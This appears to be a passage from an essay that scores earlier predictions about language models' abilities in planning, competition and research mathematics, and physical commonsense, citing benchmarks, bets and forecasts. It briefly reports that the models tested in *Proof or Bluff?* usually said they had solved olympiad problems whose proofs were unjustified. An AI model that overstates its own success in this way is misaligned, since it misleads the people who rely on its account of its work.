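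The checker has to be separate from the model because models were poor judges of plans. In the PlanBench tests, GPT-4 could say whether a plan was valid, and give a correct reason when it wasn't, only 59% of the time. With a sound checker, the system can still fail to find a plan, but it will never return an invalid one. The 2024 paper cites earlier tests in which this arrangement solved 82% of a sample of Blocksworld problems and 70% of a set of problems about moving packages by truck and plane.

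The checker guarantees only that a plan follows the written rules. If someone forgets to state that a truck has limited space, the checker will approve plans that overload it.

A model can also write a program that solves a whole family of problems, instead of planning each one separately. In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4's best programs solved every test problem in six of seven domains. When the researchers removed the meaningful names, its programs solved nothing in four of the seven, so GPT-4 relied on familiar words here too.

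### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a group at Apple made the case against reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which drew far more attention than any of Kambhampati's papers. They tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could increase a step at a time. These included Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models did better than plain ones on medium-sized puzzles, but past a certain size success fell to zero. Near that point, the models' reasoning got shorter as the puzzles got larger. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

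Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credited Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. Among other objections, he correctly pointed out that Apple had marked models wrong for not solving river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, which are known to have no solution.

His objection about output length is only partly right. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. At ten tokens a move, that is about 330,000 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000. But ten disks need only 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, which is well within the limit, and the models were already failing there. Apple's researchers reported that the first wrong move in the ten-disk puzzle often came around move 100.

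Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves, and they handled 15 disks easily. This shows that a model can know the method even if it fails to write out a long list of moves. The result is weak evidence about planning, though, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a Spanish group (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) then reran two of the puzzles. The models worked through the Tower of Hanoi in stages, which removes the length problem, but still failed at around eight disks. On river crossings that have a solution, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. These results support Apple's finding for the Tower of Hanoi but not for river crossings, and neither supports the broad title of Apple's paper.

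### Planning-competition problems

The International Planning Competition, where researchers enter classical planners, uses much harder problems than five-block Blocksworld. In mid-2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* reported that the two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, still scored 63.4% on a mixed set, with poor results in the complex domains.

That November Augusto Corrêa and two other planning researchers released a tougher comparison, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They have since extended it to newer models under the title *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). They generated 360 new problems in eight competition domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model got one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked the plans. Each classical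 planner got 30 minutes per problem. The classical planners included LAMA, which earlier studies usually compared with models, and Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 competition.

| System | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

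GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 answer directly, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write out their reasoning first. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps, which LeCun's formula would make extremely unlikely at a 1% error rate.

Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu 44 to 23 on a sandwich-making problem with repetitive plans, but lost 16 to 31 on one about coordinating planetary rovers. The planners ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while the models needed large clusters of graphics processors.

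Gemini's reasoning showed that, even with random names, it often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure, so its score may partly reflect recall. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total when the names were scrambled.

Google DeepMind then tested whether its Gemini 3 Pro could produce plans that were as short as possible as well as valid. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave it target blocks buried in many towers and asked it to move them into a single stack. Gemini found the shortest possible plans with more than 100 target blocks, while the classical planner LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25. Gemini also solved large problems when the researchers disguised the towers as an abstract graph, though it began to fail at smaller sizes.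 The graph has the same star shape as the maze that Bachmann and Nagarajan's small models, which had to answer immediately, failed to solve. Gemini wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the plan, which is consistent with working through the problem in order.

I would not read this as a general win over planners. The simple rule of moving whatever covers a target to the table and then building the stack solves these problems. The planner that guarantees shortest plans got only 60 seconds per problem. Bohnet and colleagues write of "near-perfect precision" in the abstract, but they also report that in the main series, where the number of targets grows, Gemini solved about 58% of the problems and found the shortest plan for only 21%.

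Plain models have improved more slowly. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model, on 40 short Blocksworld problems with the names scrambled to varying degrees. The model's success rate fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 40% with every name replaced. The sample is small and the margins of error overlap slightly, but the problems were otherwise identical. The 40% is well above the scrambled scores from 2023, although the 2026 problems were easy and the instructions asked the model to reason through the steps.

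### Impossible goals and agents that act

Recognising that no plan exists is harder than finding one, because a single working sequence of actions proves that a goal is reachable, while proving the opposite means ruling out every sequence. Consistent with this, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found that larger size and longer reasoning made eleven open models with up to 27 billion parameters better at judging whether an action is allowed and what it changes, but helped little with judging which states are reachable at all. The strongest commercial models, which they did not test, may be different.

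Language models still struggled to recognize unsolvable problems in October 2026. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 problems, ten of them impossible, and the models identified the impossible ones in under 10% of attempts. On the solvable problems, the best combination of model and instructions succeeded 78% of the time when the model wrote a whole plan in advance. When models acted one step at a time, and any forbidden action ended the attempt, none succeeded more than 40% of the time.

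That drop is odd. Acting step by step should never be harder, since an agent can always ask for the full description, write its plan first and then carry it out. But the agents mostly changed things without checking the current state, and most failed attempts ended with a forbidden action. At least one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and old by then, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

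### Three verdicts

The claim was borne out for plain language models. Every one in these tests planned unreliably without outside help, and most did far worse when the names in the problems were changed. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 360 competition problems, and none with random names. The claim is false only if "cannot plan" means never producing a valid plan, since even GPT-3 solved a few problems. The prediction that no plain model will ever plan reliably is still open.

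Newer results from reasoning models refute the broad claim that language models cannot plan, which people kept repeating after these models arrived. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its plans without tools and solved more competition problems than the best classical planner in the comparison. Kambhampati's group had never flatly said that reasoning models cannot plan, and the title of its 2024 paper left that as a question. Its narrower judgement that o1-preview was much better but still fragile and expensive was right at the time.

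The prediction that language models could not guarantee valid plans has held, and a higher score can't change that. The classical planner LAMA failed on 156 of the 360 problems, but any plan it does return follows the rules it was given. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115, and a user without a checker would have no dependable way to tell its bad plans from its good ones. The plan checker VAL can supply the guarantee when someone has written the rules down formally, which people rarely do for the plans they make at work or at home.

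## The claim that language models cannot do serious mathematics

Predictions about mathematics are easier to test than predictions about most subjects, because a person or program can usually check whether an answer is right. But "serious mathematics" covers several achievements, which language models reached at different times. Finding the numerical answer to a contest problem is easier than writing a proof that convinces an examiner, and both are easier than proving something new.

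### Forecasts for the MATH benchmark

In March 2021 Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues at Berkeley released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions with short answers that a program can check. The best model that year scored 6.9%. The researchers wrote that scaling was "not currently solving MATH" and that real progress would probably take new algorithms.

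That August, Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on the test by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. They expected slightly more than 50% by 2025. Steinhardt, who had expected the test to stay hard for some time, wrote that the forecast "still just seems wild to me".

| By the end of | Forecast made in August 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
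| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The last score comes from *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a public Metaculus forecasting question that closed at the end of 2024. The record in June 2023 was already higher than the forecast for 2025.

Google's Minerva, a large language model with extra training on mathematical text, set the 2022 record. Steinhardt then made his own forecasts, and reported in his review, *AI forecasting two years in*, that the June 2023 score fell at the 41st percentile of his prediction, so he had slightly overestimated progress. He ranked himself level with the Metaculus crowd and ahead of the AI experts and generalist forecasters who took part in a separate 2022 tournament. In that tournament's first round, the generalists gave a 95% chance that the best score in 2024 would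 be below 55%, but the best score passed 55% in 2023.

Steinhardt's questions did not allow calculators, because many contest problems become easy once a program can try a thousand cases. In the summer of 2023, GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could run code, while the official record was 69.6%. Whether the 2021 remark about new algorithms was right depends on how new an algorithm must be to count. Minerva's gain came mostly from size, better data and written working, but the 94.8% came from OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

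### The odds on an olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. Contestants must write proofs, so a correct answer earns little on its own.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, discussed how AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in November 2021. Christiano set out their odds in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky's probability for gold was "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

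In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to 169 domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records of prediction). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to AI reaching gold-medal scores, which two systems did in July 2025. Because the event happened, each Brier score below is (1 − p)², where p is the probability forecast.

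| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| Anyone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

An event with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so comparing the forecasters is more useful than judging any one of them. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's Brier score would have been 0.006 and Yudkowsky's 0.026, where lower is better, putting Christiano ahead by only 0.02. Because an AI did win gold, Yudkowsky is ahead by 0.14. Christiano had planned to count the result in a similar way. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability, so a success would double his weight relative to Christiano's, while a failure would raise Christiano's relative weight by only about a tenth.

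The tournament's participants also underestimated the MATH results. Domain experts had given the actual outcome a probability of 21.4% and superforecasters 9.3%, for Brier scores of 0.62 and 0.82. Both groups expected more progress than there was on renewable hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

### Apple's altered school problems

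Models might score well on math tests by remembering the problems. In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a standard test of primary-school arithmetic, and turned each into a template whose names and numbers a program could change. They generated 50 versions of each problem and ran about two dozen models on them. A model that understands the method should do equally well on all 50 versions of a problem.

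Many of the smaller models did worse when the numbers changed, but the strongest hardly did, and GPT-4o stayed at around 95%. Every model's score also varied between versions of the test, though chance explains much of that. If a model is right 95% of the time, its score on sets of 100 independent questions will have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

Adding irrelevant details lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65%, and by 17.5% even for the reasoning model o1-preview. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis.

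Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current language models cannot do "genuine logical reasoning" and instead reproduce steps from their training data. The first claim is hard to test because they did not say what result would count as genuine reasoning. A more ordinary explanation for the kiwi mistake is that school problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so a model could learn to use every number it is given, as pupils do. Either way, a model that makes this mistake is unsafe for real calculations, where irrelevant numbers are common.

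### Four olympiads

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. They solved four of the six problems but neither of the two in combinatorics. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions. The systems had easier conditions than the contestants, since people translated the problems into a formal language by hand and the systems took up to three days on some of them. AlphaProof combines a language model with a search method that DeepMind developed for board games, and a program checks its proofs, so this was at most a success for a language model with tools.

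In March 2025, Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues gave reasoning models the six problems of the US mathematical olympiad soon after the contest, before any model could have trained on them. Experienced human markers graded the full written solutions. In the results, published in *Proof or Bluff?*, almost every model earned less than 5% of the points, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 25%. Similar models were doing well at the time on contests that check only the final number. In their proofs, though, the tested models relied on unjustified claims and generalised from a few small cases, and they usually said they had solved the problem.

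In July 2025, an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it wrote ordinary prose proofs within the contest's time limits, and former medallists, rather than the olympiad itself, graded them. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score with official certification. In a statement reproduced in a comment on Redwood Research's blog, OpenAI described its system as "an LLM doing math and not a specific formal math system".

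Neither model was available to the public. The MathArena project, whose researchers also worked on *Proof or Bluff?*, tested publicly available models on the same problems. The best scored 31%, below the bronze threshold. The March finding therefore still applied in July to the models most people could use.

The result settled the bet, though there was some room for argument. Christiano and Yudkowsky had started from a challenge that required an open-source system, a condition Yudkowsky had called a "foolish little real-world obstacle". The terms posted on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the prediction market that tracked the question, required only a credible public announcement about an AI built before 15 July 2025. One reader at first thought OpenAI's result didn't yet meet the bet's standards, but Christiano confirmed the outcome.

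His 4% forecast, on whether an AI would solve the hardest problem, did much better. He had said he was surer about the hardest problems than about the medal, since an AI could win gold in a year with easy problems. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. But Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as happened that year, and neither system solved problem 3. In 2025 every model failed problem 6. His score on the 4% forecast is 0.0016.

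In July 2026, a year later, several AI systems solved the hardest problem as well and scored a perfect 42 at the Shanghai olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*. Companies marked some of these entries themselves. A company that marks its own model can submit the best of many attempts or choose a marker who misses a gap in a proof, so a score certified by the olympiad is better evidence.

### What a Lean proof settles

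In a natural-language proof, the author explains in words why each step follows, and a reader decides whether to believe it. Readers can give partial credit and learn the idea, but they can also miss a mistake, especially in a long proof whose author they can't question. A formal proof is written in code, and a proof checker such as Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Some of its conventions are surprising, such as that dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers. A careless translation of a conjecture can therefore be easy to prove while the original remains unresolved. Someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually far quicker than reading the proof.

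A proof in Lean is very good evidence that the theorem is true, but weaker evidence of what the model can do unaided, because Lean may have rejected thousands of bad attempts first. Prose proofs written in two marked sessions without outside help test the model's own ability. Converting published proofs into checkable code is a separate skill, and is one of the tasks in a bet that Marcus made with a former OpenAI employee.

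### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with several hundred problems ranging up to research level. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said of some of the hardest, "I think they will resist AIs for several years at least." *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay that includes a benchmark contributor's recollections, describes a general feeling at the launch that the problems were safe for years and that machines would not pass 5%. Within months, models were scoring 10 to 25%. The 25% figure was OpenAI's own for its unreleased o3, and Epoch measured about 10% when the public version came out.

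Epoch then commissioned Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. Contributors aimed to write questions that a professional mathematician might spend time on or give to an advanced postdoc. Each answer had to be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more, so lucky guesses are ruled out and nobody has to check a proof. In April 2025, scores on such problems were "indistinguishable from zero". When Epoch released the tier that July, the best score was about 5%.

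By May 2026 a Google DeepMind system of cooperating agents had solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), including three that no earlier system had solved. These figures exclude the two public sample problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and that the developers saw neither. The test differed from Epoch's usual runs, so the score isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

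On 12 June Epoch replaced the whole benchmark after finding errors in 42% of its problems. The corrected version has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, and Epoch bases its main scores on the private problems. Scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. Some answers marked wrong on the old version were probably correct but didn't match an incorrect answer key.

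In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, solving 40 of 41 problems after two public ones were excluded. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that the model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The September score came 22 months after Tao predicted that the benchmark would resist AI for "several years at least", and Tier 4 is harder than the benchmark he was describing.

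There are still reasons for caution about the FrontierMath results. OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and had access to many of the problems, though Epoch kept some back. Models can run code in Epoch's tests, and the benchmark checks only a numerical answer, so a model could calculate some cases, spot a pattern and apply it without working out why it holds. That would be cheating in an olympiad, but it is a normal way for mathematicians to find a conjecture.

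### Erdős problems

Open problems avoid the last difficulty, and nobody can have trained a model on their solutions. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand such problems, from minor puzzles to some of the hardest questions in combinatorics and number theory. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and their status.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on Twitter that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers. Finding those papers was useful, but none of it was new mathematics. Weil deleted the post.

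Real proofs followed in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems and Harmonic's Aristotle converted the proofs into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that mathematicians generally regard these problems as relatively easy. Problem 397 had already appeared in the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Problem 728 was still open, but it was minor and was solved with known methods.

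Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve did something similar on a larger scale. A language model writes programs, another program scores them, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how a team that included Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have got any one of these in a few months, but the team needed only a day or two for each, often outside its own fields.

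On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only very slightly faster than n. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a collection of responses by mathematicians, wrote that he would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the field's most selective journal, "without any hesitation". He added that no earlier AI proof came close.

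In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is, roughly, that if a map defined by polynomials passes a certain test at every point, another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample is an explicit formula, so anyone with algebra software can check it.

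Companies announce their successes, while failed attempts mostly stay private. Tao made this point in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, and observed that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability had not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski (2026) tried to supply controlled evidence in *FrontierMath Erdős*. He chose 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, favouring ones whose solution would interest mathematicians, and gave each of five AI systems $300 to spend per problem. They solved only a few. That is remarkable by the standards of 2024, but it also shows how unusual the announced successes were. The budget was small, though, and the most famous result of the year cost far more.

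### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, asks whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had proved that they can.

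International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 100 agents first spent some 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then set about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the output alone would cost $1.3 million, more than 4,000 times what Adamczewski allowed for each Erdős problem.

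OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result on a call with reporters, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, criticised the company for doing so. OpenAI's announcement links to a paper and to the Lean code. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have learned little from its 166 dense pages. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

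The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it. Its rules require publication and then a two-year wait, and OpenAI says it won't claim the prize money. If the Lean statement matches the institute's question, little doubt remains about the theorem.

Credit for the proof is more disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a related problem about the Euler equations. OpenAI says it started work on 1 September after hearing rumours of their success, and it acknowledges that they were first on the Euler problem. Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that mathematicians were trading rumours online about the origins of OpenAI's proof, and that the company denied all the allegations. Human mathematicians had also brought Navier–Stokes close to a solution, and Martin Hairer, another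 Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium Problem to be solved. Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Hairer and Maynard, signed a statement criticising the companies' "misaligned goals". OpenAI responded by setting up an outside advisory group to help review and publish its results, but the group has no say over how fast the company pursues new ones.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by the same unreleased model. The Next Web reported that they include a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Problems. Many come with Lean proofs, and for those, mathematicians mainly need to check that the formal statements are right. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Refereeing one difficult paper can take months, so most of the manuscripts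 will probably stay unchecked for a long time, and it is too early to count them all as theorems.

### Competition, benchmark and research verdicts

The claim that language models cannot solve olympiad problems became false in July 2025, when a reasoning model won an officially certified gold with proofs written in prose. *Proof or Bluff?* made the narrower claim that the models of early 2025 could not write rigorous proofs at this level, and that claim was correct.

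The claims about benchmark mathematics were refuted, except those in *GSM-Symbolic*. The 2021 forecasts for MATH were far too low, and Tao's remark about FrontierMath was wrong on any normal meaning of "several years". *GSM-Symbolic* correctly found that irrelevant details misled the models of 2024, but its suggestion that those models lacked genuine reasoning cannot be scored without a test for genuine reasoning.

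The unit distance result is enough, even without Navier–Stokes, to refute the absolute claim that language models cannot do research mathematics. Epoch AI, which had set out to measure these abilities with unsolved problems, concluded in *About FrontierMath* that "AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics". The evidence does not show that models can solve a typical open problem at an ordinary cost, and the Erdős test suggests that they can't yet.

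Forecasts about AI automating all of mathematical research are harder to score. In interviews that Epoch AI published around the launch of FrontierMath, Tao was asked whether AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three or four years, and said "I don't see that happening". He expected a long period of collaboration between people and machines before that. If research means proving a theorem once someone has chosen it, his forecast has already failed. If it includes choosing worthwhile questions and explaining the answers to other mathematicians, the forecast is open until about the end of 2028. By August 2026, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao was describing AI as pretty good at finding and checking proofs and asking what mathematicians should want from their subject if that continues.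 Richard Borcherds, also a Fields medallist, guessed in the Epoch AI interviews that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years, so his forecast is open until the mid-2030s.

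## The claim that language models cannot reason about physical situations

Critics often say that language models don't understand the physical world. That can mean any of three things: that they can't answer written questions about physical situations, can't predict what happens next in a video, or can't control a robot. Evidence about one of these abilities is weak evidence about the others. A cat can land on a narrow shelf but can't answer a question about shelves, and a system trained on text could easily have the opposite abilities. LeCun has made all three claims, and some have proved more accurate than others.

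### The object on the pushed table

Yann LeCun's best-known example comes from a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun said this is obvious to anyone, but he believed that no text in the world explained it. He concluded that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", would never learn it.

LeCun was objecting to the data, not to statistical learning. Earlier in the interview, he said that intelligence may well be a particular kind of statistics and that its essence is the ability to predict. He thinks babies learn basic physics in their first few months, mostly by watching, and that text contains only a tiny part of what people know about the world.

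The argument depends on two false premises: that nobody has written the fact down, and that a model can learn only what somebody has written down. Physics textbooks explain friction at length. Stories and accident reports also describe trays, carts and tables with things on them, and a model is penalized less in training if it predicts that the cup is still on the tray when the waiter arrives. It can learn the regularity even if no sentence states the rule.

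Chatbots now answer LeCun's question correctly. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that, a year after the interview, GPT-4 could easily handle such questions. The question is no longer a good test, though, because the interview transcript is online and contains both the question and the answer.

Changing the situation slightly makes a better test. An object stays in place on the table only if the table accelerates at less than μg, where μ measures how well the two surfaces grip and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. With μ at 0.3, the limit is about 3 metres per second squared. If someone yanks the table harder than that, the object slips, which is how the tablecloth trick works. A marble that rolls without slipping moves only two-sevenths as far as the table, so pushing the table 70 centimetres moves the marble forward 20. LeCun's answer is wrong for the marble, so a model that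 had only memorised his example would get the marble wrong.

### Marcus and Davis's prompts

Marcus published a list of GPT-2's failures in January 2020. That August he and Davis did the same for GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts.

Marcus and Davis also published the full results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which lists 157 tests of about 80 examples. Summers-Stay ran most of the examples twice, once with the software always picking the most probable token and once with some randomness. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) later counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, a success rate of 45%. That rate doesn't measure how GPT-3 did on ordinary questions, because they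 had written the prompts to be hard and dropped any that AI Dungeon, a game running on a version of GPT-3, answered sensibly.

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander retested some of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 for his Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet*. He used the original wording and also tried a similar example of his own each time, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's. These are some of the prompts about physical things, shortened.

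| Situation in the prompt | What the older model wrote | What the 2022 model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five trophies (GPT-2) | Three |
| Keys left in a pub, owner goes home | Keys are on an old genie in a tower in England (GPT-2) | Keys are in the owner's purse |
| Water bottle breaks and all the water comes out | Six to eight drops of beer remain (GPT-2) | About a third of a litre remains |
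| Dining table is wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half (GPT-3) | Take the legs off the table |
| A little grape juice falls into cranberry juice, and you drink it | You are now dead (GPT-3) | You take a sip to see if it tastes worse |

The newer model got five to seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly they are marked, and Alexander gave it 4.5 out of six on the GPT-3 prompts. It did worse on the physical questions than on the prompts overall. Several of its correct answers on the GPT-2 list were about which language people speak in a given town, while the two clear failures, the keys and the bottle, were both about where an object had ended up.

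Some failures came from the format of the test. A story prompt doesn't indicate that the continuation should solve a logic puzzle, and Alexander thought that someone who says "my keys are now" is usually about to say that they have moved. When he rewrote the prompt as a question with a space for the answer, the model answered that the keys were on the table in the bar. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar experiment with the GPT-2 prompts. The questions were presented to GPT-3 as part of a conversation with Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly, and the post reports good answers to all of them.

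### What the re-test could not show

Alexander tested only prompts that an older model had got wrong, so he could find improvements but not new mistakes, as Davis pointed out. This matters because the models' answers are partly random. If the newer model were no better than the old one, and each had a 45% chance of getting any prompt right, re-running six failures would still produce at least four successes about a quarter of the time. That assumption is extreme, because a prompt that has failed once is probably harder than average, but six prompts are too few to rule out luck.

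Marcus reported in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that Davis had run the whole set of GPT-3 prompts on the newer model, and that the improvement was much smaller. The newer model gave fewer absurd answers and some new correct ones, but it also got some prompts wrong that the older one had got right. Davis also tried adding "Let's think step by step", an instruction that had raised scores on several benchmarks. When he told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again, the model reasoned that someone must bury the cow, that a new cow must then be born, and that this takes nine months.

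Marcus accepted that a model was now more likely to get any given example right, but his main point was that the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", remained. He offered to bet that within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

Alexander declined the bet in a second post on Astral Codex Ten because he expected them to succeed. He was right to decline, since the bet was a poor measure of how good GPT-4 was. A model that gets 99% of prompts right will still fail about three times in 300, and two people who know where models tend to go wrong will find failures faster than that. The failure rate on questions chosen in advance would be a better measure.

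He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is a tiny sample, but he used her mistakes to argue that GPT-3's mistakes don't prove it has no model of the world. His reasoning was that nobody thinks a five-year-old lacks some part of the brain that adults have, so her mistakes don't prove that she has no model of the world.

Marcus and Alexander disagree about where a world model comes from. Marcus thinks knowledge of objects, places and causes has to be explicit, and that training a network on more text only gives it longer patterns of words to match. Alexander thinks a large enough network might develop a world model from ordinary pattern-matching, as a brain does. GPT-2 had about a billion adjustable weights and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. By a rough count that Alexander called irresponsible, the equivalent figure for the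 brain is a hundred trillion. He said he was close to 50-50 on whether scale alone would be enough, but didn't see how the failures of much smaller networks could settle it.

Harder tests have since appeared, such as the new planning problems that Corrêa and colleagues generated. A model can write a long valid plan for these problems only if it keeps track of where the objects are. Marcus and Davis called this ability object tracking, but they never tested it at this length. Planning problems leave out weight, friction and breakage, however, so they cover only part of what people know about physical things.

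LeCun's prediction about text was wrong. The 2022 version of GPT-3 was trained on text and could work out that a table goes through a doorway more easily without its legs. The wider claim that language models have no "genuine" model of the world can't be scored without a test that a model would have to pass. Alexander suggested one when he gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning questions, perhaps beating a ten-year-old at them. That forecast is still open.

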